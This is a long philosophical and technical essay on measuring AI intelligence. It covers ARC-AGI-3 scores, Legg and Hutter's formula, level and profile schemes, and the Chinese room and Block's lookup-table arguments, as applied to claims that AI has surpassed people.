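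A harness that contains human advice, however, can raise a model's score on some games without helping it on unfamiliar ones. In April 2026 ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a harness, built with as much human know-how as possible, that scored 95.3% on the public games. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had tailored its harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a clear example of Chollet's bought skill. He sensibly rules out any harness that is made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but allows general features that any customer can use, provided the company reports the settings and the cost.

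Astra's score on the standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, because every model gets the same help. Its score with the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing it with people, since people can remember what they were thinking.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. For the maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

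### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the typical player as the median among those who finished the level, a lower standard than the second-best of ten players. The players came from a group of about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not choose for skill at puzzles. Astra therefore learnt these games from less experience than an ordinary person needs, but the result doesn't show that it learns faster than a gifted person.

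The 99.9% run also cost more than a person. Its total cost was $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. That is roughly eight times the $18 or so that a person earned for completing one. ARC Prize also estimates the electricity equivalent of a player's brain at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but comparing that with the price of an AI service isn't fair, because the price covers chips and staff as well as power.

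ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. The foundation says it made clear at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it can't fairly be accused of changing the standard afterwards.

Chollet had nevertheless said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize had also expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Anyone who shared that expectation should now think AI is considerably closer to human learning than they did in March, and ARC Prize itself calls Astra a step change.

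Chollet's own definition gives a better reason for caution. His formula divides by priors as well as experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gets inside the game. It can't measure how much useful knowledge a model brings from training, which may include many similar games now that the format is public. A score is less informative once developers optimise for it, as a review is when a paper was written to please the reviewer.

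There is some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this fits training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic used. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so the fair complaint is that nobody has measured the prior knowledge of either people or models.

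### A sum over every possible environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into a single sentence, which Chollet quotes: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turned it into a formula:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it a reward, such as a game. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that could simulate it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

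An environment with K = 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that goes from complete failure to perfection in the complex environment adds less than 0.001 to its total. It would add more, 0.00125, by raising its reward in the simple one from 0.50 to 0.51. An agent would need 128 perfect results at K = 10 to match one at K = 3. A single hard feat therefore adds very little, and an agent can reach a high total only by doing well in a great many environments, including nearly all the simple ones.

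This makes the measure a poor guide to an achievement such as the Riemann proof. An environment that rewards a correct proof has to include a way to check it. Even if the check took only 1,000 bits to describe, the environment's weight would be 2<sup>−1000</sup>, which is effectively zero. Driving and conversation would also get almost no weight. K also measures the length of the description, not the difficulty of the task. The rules of Go fit on a page, but it took decades to build a program that could beat the best players.

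Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's measure needs a reference machine, an idealised computer whose language fixes every K. If a different machine made K = 3 for the complex environment and K = 10 for the simple one, their weights would swap. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. Someone who wanted a particular agent to score highest could choose a language in which the environments that suit that agent have the shortest programs.

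A defender can point out that switching between two languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number may be large, and even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Bennett argues more broadly that Chollet and Legg and Hutter all try to measure software on its own, when success always depends on the body or hardware through which the software acts and on the world it acts in. Astra's two scores illustrate this, since only the software around the model changed. Bennett prefers to call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids choosing weights, but leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

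Legg and Hutter still use a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, places machines on a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI. The report describes a superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. That is a higher standard than Bostrom's, since he compared machines with individual brains.

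Hector Zenil of King's College London has used related mathematics to build a test that isn't modelled on people. He regards science as compression, in which a short rule replaces a long list of observations. For example, each number in the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 is double the one before, and a system that can only repeat the list has missed that rule. In his test, systems have to find such rules, work backwards from data to what produced it, and predict how short sequences continue.

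In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says some newer language models did worse than older ones. He thinks companies are tuning them for tests based on human abilities. He also complains that ARC requires a system to behave like a human. Chollet would accept this, since he deliberately restricts the comparison to tasks that people can do.

Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible. No human meets that definition, and a machine could fall far short of it and still be better than every scientist alive. His test may well show that a model is worse at compression than its predecessor, but a model's failure to be flawless is not evidence against the claim that AI has surpassed people.

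### A superintelligence that can't drive

When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI, said it showed that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, objected on 22 November 2026 that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could (NDTV, 2026). Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. LeCun added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

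This is the objection from the uneven profile, that a system superhuman at some tasks fails at others that people find easy. LeCun combines it with Chollet's point about learning, since he complains both about how much data AI systems need to learn to drive and about how well they then drive.

One person replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. That is a fair correction, but 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 99,000 hours, and a billion hours is about 10,000 times as much. A better reply would mention evolution, which gave the teenager eyes, reflexes and a sense of space. Chollet would count those as priors, and nobody knows how to measure them in hours.

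Another reply was that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, so it doesn't matter what anyone calls level 5. That may answer the complaint about skill, at least where those cars operate, but it doesn't answer the complaint about learning, because a system can drive very safely and still need enormous amounts of data to learn.

A third person said LeCun sounded like people in 2024 who mocked ChatGPT for failing to count the letter R in "strawberry". The comparison is a good warning against treating a present weakness as permanent, though the ARC-AGI-3 scores are a better example of such a weakness than the strawberry error. But Musk claimed that superintelligence had already arrived, so a present weakness counts against his claim even if it disappears next year.

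LeCun's examples are weaker evidence against Altman's claim about scientists, because driving isn't part of a mathematician's job and the program that drives a car isn't the one that helped prove the theorem. Stronger evidence would be an intellectual task that good scientists find easy but the model that helped with the proof finds hard, such as abandoning a weak research idea for a better one. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at this.

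### Profiles, levels and ladders

If abilities are so uneven, one alternative is to report them separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and divides intelligence into ten abilities, based on a psychological theory of human abilities. The ten include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed and several kinds of memory, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with 0% for storing new long-term memories.

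Under this scheme, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add almost nothing to a system's score, because mathematics is worth at most 10% and a system gets all of that by matching a well-educated adult. This cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the profile useless for showing that a machine has surpassed people. Adding up the points also partly defeats the purpose of a profile. A system with perfect scores for nine abilities and zero for long-term memory would get 90%, which sounds nearly human, even though it could not remember what it had learned the day before.

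Bostrom described much the same weakness in 2026, when he compared using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job" (quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). Astra's notes and condensed history helped it within a game, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can carry useful experience from one month's work to the next.

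*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does include a level for AI that surpasses people. It ranks performance from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). It also separates narrow systems from general ones, so AlphaFold can be superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins without being generally intelligent. A general system has to do well at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so Chollet's kind of test would count but LeCun's driving test wouldn't, because driving is a physical task.

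This is probably the most useful scheme for judging Altman's claim, because he has to specify both how good the AI is and over what range of work. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and current systems would score much higher on a list dominated by mathematics and programming than on one that gave equal weight to running a laboratory and supervising students.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the comparison altogether. In an article that The Week quotes, they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and they think its fluent language misleads people into thinking it is catching up.

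Psychologists can roughly rank people with a single number because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Machines that learn in a different way may not show the same pattern, and the two models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 and badly on ARC-AGI-3 show how poorly one score can predict another. Riemer and Peter are therefore right that an overall ranking of people and current AI depends on how much weight each ability gets.

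Some comparisons still make sense without an overall ranking of intelligence. We can ask, for example, whether a system is better than a particular group of mathematicians at proving theorems. A clear overall ranking could also become possible later. If a machine became better than people at every intellectual task, it would rank above them however the tasks were weighted.

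## The Chinese room and the lookup table

François Chollet discounts many achievements because engineers can give a system skill by training it on more data, but he thinks a well-designed test can still reveal intelligence. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block went further and denied that performance on any test could prove intelligence. Each imagined a system that answers questions as well as a person does. Searle argued that his system understands nothing, and Block argued that his has no intelligence.

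### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to a program from Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A person would say that the man didn't eat it, although the story never mentions this, and the program could draw similar conclusions. Its supporters said that it literally understood the stories. Searle's argument against them has six steps:

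1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they refer only to the shapes of the symbols.
3. He receives a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (background knowledge about restaurants, for example), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.
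5. With practice and better rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program handles symbols by their form (syntax) regardless of their meaning (semantics). He still holds that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He says an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

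The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the batches of symbols and his scratch paper, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

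This answer is weaker than it looks. Searle infers that the system can't understand because it is part of a man who doesn't, but a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a leaky house contains a watertight box. We also have to imagine a man with abilities far beyond any real person's. If a language model does 100 billion multiplications for each token, a man doing one a second would need about 3,200 years to produce the first token. It is hard to trust an intuition about what would be going on inside someone who could do this in his head.

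Searle has a good point that defenders of the systems reply have no independent reason for saying that the system understands. They say so because it gives the right answers, but the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. So the reply shows that Searle hasn't proved his case, but not that the system understands.

Others made the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle first points out that this concedes handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. A defender of the robot reply can object again that Searle is looking for understanding in the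 man instead of the whole robot.

Searle's position is hardest to accept when the program simulates every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man running this simulation by opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports that Searle accepted the consequences of his view and would conclude that his best friend had never been a person if the friend turned out to have a microchip instead of a brain.

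### Understanding and surpassing

Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, and his argument doesn't limit how good they could become. If the man in the room followed a program that proved a new theorem, the proof would be correct even if he didn't understand it.

Searle's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that machines have surpassed people in what they can do. Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious, and a machine could meet that definition without understanding anything in Searle's sense. The argument matters if someone also claims that a machine understands number theory because it has proved a theorem.

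The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject the link Searle draws between understanding and consciousness could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness. They could then grant that the machine feels nothing and still credit it with understanding the proof.

Searle's argument doesn't support predictions that AI will fail at some task because it lacks understanding, though people sometimes use it that way. Aaronson complains that critics often claim a thinking machine is impossible in principle, and then defend this by listing things machines will never do. If a machine later does these things, the prediction was wrong, but the argument about understanding is unaffected.

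### Block's machine

Block set out to refute the view that intelligence is just the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the argument runs as follows:

1. There is a limit to how much two people can type in an hour, and English has a finite number of words. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore finite, though enormous.
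2. In some of these conversations, everything one party types is sensible. A large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It continues like this for the hour.
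5. The machine responds sensibly whatever the judge types, but it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the list.
6. Sensible answers are therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the system produces them.

Block compares the machine to a man, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block also anticipates the objection that the machine couldn't discuss this week's news. He answers that its programmers could give it the personality of a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years, and that ignorance of the news doesn't make anyone unintelligent.

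Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. His conclusion still bears on comparisons with people, because a machine with no intelligence can't be more intelligent than a person.

Block writes that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not theirs, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. Today's language models learn from examples, so his argument doesn't automatically count against them.

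### A table larger than the universe

No one could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 1,000 words is:

10,000<sup>1,000</sup> = (10<sup>4</sup>)<sup>1,000</sup> = 10<sup>4,000</sup>

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, a table for conversations of 20 words would use them all. Aaronson cites a higher physical limit of about 10<sup>122</sup> bits for any process we could observe, which would extend the table to only about 30 words.

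Most of those strings are gibberish, so the table could be smaller. Block considers an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences would still need 10<sup>1,500</sup> entries, and even a six-sentence conversation would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

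The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has used limits of this kind to defend the Turing test. Shieber (2015), *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, calculates from the information capacity of space and time that a memorising machine could pass only a test lasting a few seconds. He had already argued that the test works if we ask for statistical proof instead of logical proof (Shieber, 2006). Shieber (2007), *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, takes its title from a computer science method in which a checker keeps asking unpredictable questions until a successful bluff becomes extremely unlikely. For example, if a table had answers to a hypothetical one in ten of the remarks a judge might make at each turn, its chance of getting through 20 turns would be one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

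Aaronson is more interested in how the table grows. Doubling the length of the conversation squares the number of entries, so 10<sup>4,000</sup> becomes 10<sup>8,000</sup>, whereas a person can talk for twice as long with the same brain. In 2011 he considered whether every program able to pass the test would have to grow as fast as the table, and found no compelling evidence that it would. GPT-4.5 has since passed a Turing test on real computers, which is good evidence that a program can pass without such a table, at least in short conversations.

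Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it. He also argued that anyone who requires the machine to give sensible answers efficiently, without a gigantic search, has already accepted his main point that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine.

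Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block is asking what "intelligence" means and Shieber is asking what a test result is evidence for. A student could in principle get a perfect score on a 200-question exam by guessing every answer, so a perfect score isn't the same thing as knowledge, but an examiner would be foolish to take that possibility seriously. Similarly, we can be sure that no real machine gets through a long conversation by looking up every reply, but this rules out only one unintelligent method.

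McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a different reply, which doesn't depend on the table's size. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. If an intelligent program were possible, an automatic procedure could in principle turn it into a table that stores every reply beside the remarks that lead to it. The table would need to include delays, since the judge might notice if the machine answered 40,803 ÷ 203 as quickly as 347 + 702. McDermott argues that we should credit this table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program, so we can't dismiss it as obviously unintelligent.

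He is right that Block can't assume that people wrote the replies. But it seems more natural to say that the thinking took place when the original program worked out the replies, and that the table is a recording of that thinking. Block considers a table that arose by cosmic accident just as unintelligent as one that people wrote.

### Discovery compared with conversation

Block's table gives a reason to prefer discoveries to conversation as a test. To write the table's conversational replies, the team needs to know only what a sensible person would say, which any sensible person knows. But they can include a proof that nobody has found only if they already have it or have a way of finding it. So a machine that produces a correct proof that nobody knew before cannot merely be repeating its programmers.

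They could still write down every possible string of symbols, including the proof, but the machine would then have to find the right one. Aaronson explains that the work of checking a proof grows manageably with its length, while finding one may be intractable. A program could go through the strings in order and check each in Lean. But with 100 possible characters, there are 10<sup>2,000</sup> strings of just 1,000 characters, and the shortened version of the Riemann proof has about 76,000 lines. The proof must have come from a method vastly more efficient than trying every string.

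That method may belong partly to a human partner, as in the work of Levent Alpöge and Claude, and it need not involve general intelligence. Blind evolutionary search produced a good antenna without any understanding of radio. A new output is not enough either. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, gives the example of a straight line fitted to data, which predicts values that nobody has measured even though the formula has no intelligence. A hard proof is much better evidence than such a prediction because no comparably simple recipe exists for finding it.

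A program's discoveries are also no evidence against Searle's argument. The man in the Chinese room could carry out by hand every step a program takes to find a new proof, and Searle would say that the man had understood none of it.

Block also imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in that person's body. It needs no table, and if the person was a mathematician, it would prove whatever new theorems she would have proved. Block thinks that even this machine, which could make discoveries, is arguably unintelligent, because it calculates the paths of particles and doesn't do mathematics. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and his judgement is much less compelling here than it was for the table, because everything that guides the mathematician's reasoning would have a counterpart in the simulation, whereas the table has no counterpart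 to reasoning.

### A cascade of evidence

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks revived the dispute in *Nature* in February 2026 by arguing that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

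They don't rely on one decisive test. Johnson, writing for their university, describes a "cascade" of evidence with three levels:

- *Turing-test level*: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.
- *Expert level*: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
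- *Superhuman level*: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his colleagues say that leading models have met the first two levels, and that the third is not required because almost no one meets it. They wrote before the Riemann proof, which is at least a candidate for the third level. But Chen warns against confusing general intelligence with superintelligence, so even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't show that AI has surpassed people.

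Their case depends on judging people and machines by the same standard. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue, much as Turing did in reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, that we judge whether other people understand by their "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". They add that we credit people with general intelligence on much less evidence than language models have provided. Success across many fields is also harder to explain by a narrow trick than success in one.

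Searle had answered a version of this argument in 1980. He said the question was what he was attributing to other people when he said they understood Chinese, not how he knew that they did. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't tell us how to find out whether a machine has what he was attributing to people.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more useful answer in a comment on Daily Nous. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if she knew that many people were making imitation fruit. Maudlin thinks the same applies to intelligence. Other people's behaviour is good evidence that they think as we do, because we know they are built like us. The same behaviour is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, because we know engineers trained it to produce human-like text. Treating the two cases differently takes account of everything we know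 about machines, so it isn't prejudice against them.

But Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent. The lookup table shows that some systems that give good answers lack intelligence, but someone still has to show that a language model is enough like the table to lack it too.

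### Feser's reply

The philosopher Edward Feser tries to show this in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). He first objects that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if "cognitive" just means requiring intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold instead of pyrite. Likewise, a definition that a good imitation would satisfy can't show that a machine is not an imitation. Feser takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to another. On his view, skill in mathematics or science follows from that ability but is not the same thing.

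He dismisses the cascade as "a stale appeal to the Turing test". He is partly right, since all three levels concern behaviour. But Turing's game rewards a machine for seeming human, whereas the expert level requires correct answers to hard problems, which are difficult to get by charming or fooling a judge.

Feser's best argument is an analogy with stage magic. We know that the conjurors Penn and Teller use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods, so a more impressive trick doesn't make it any more likely that they have real magical powers. Feser thinks we likewise know that a computer works only on the physical form of symbols, never on their meaning, so more data and better programs can only make the simulation more convincing.

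The analogy works if we know enough about the method to rule out the real thing. We know enough about a conjuring trick because someone can explain exactly where the coin went. Engineers can explain how they trained a language model, but they can't explain in comparable detail how it arrives at a proof. Bergen says that he and other researchers "do not understand why we were successful". Brain cells, too, respond to electrical and chemical signals and not directly to meanings. If this shows that a computer can't understand, it seems to show that a brain can't either. Feser can avoid that conclusion because he holds that the human intellect is not wholly physical, but someone who doesn't share this view needs another reason to treat brains and computers differently.

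Readers of Feser's blog asked him whether his view implies that there is anything a computer will never be able to do. In the post, he says that a program's failures often expose its lack of understanding, but that fixing them would only improve the imitation. On that view, no achievement could be evidence that a machine understands. Feser could therefore accept everything Sam Altman says about AI doing better work than the best scientists, and object only to the word "smarter".
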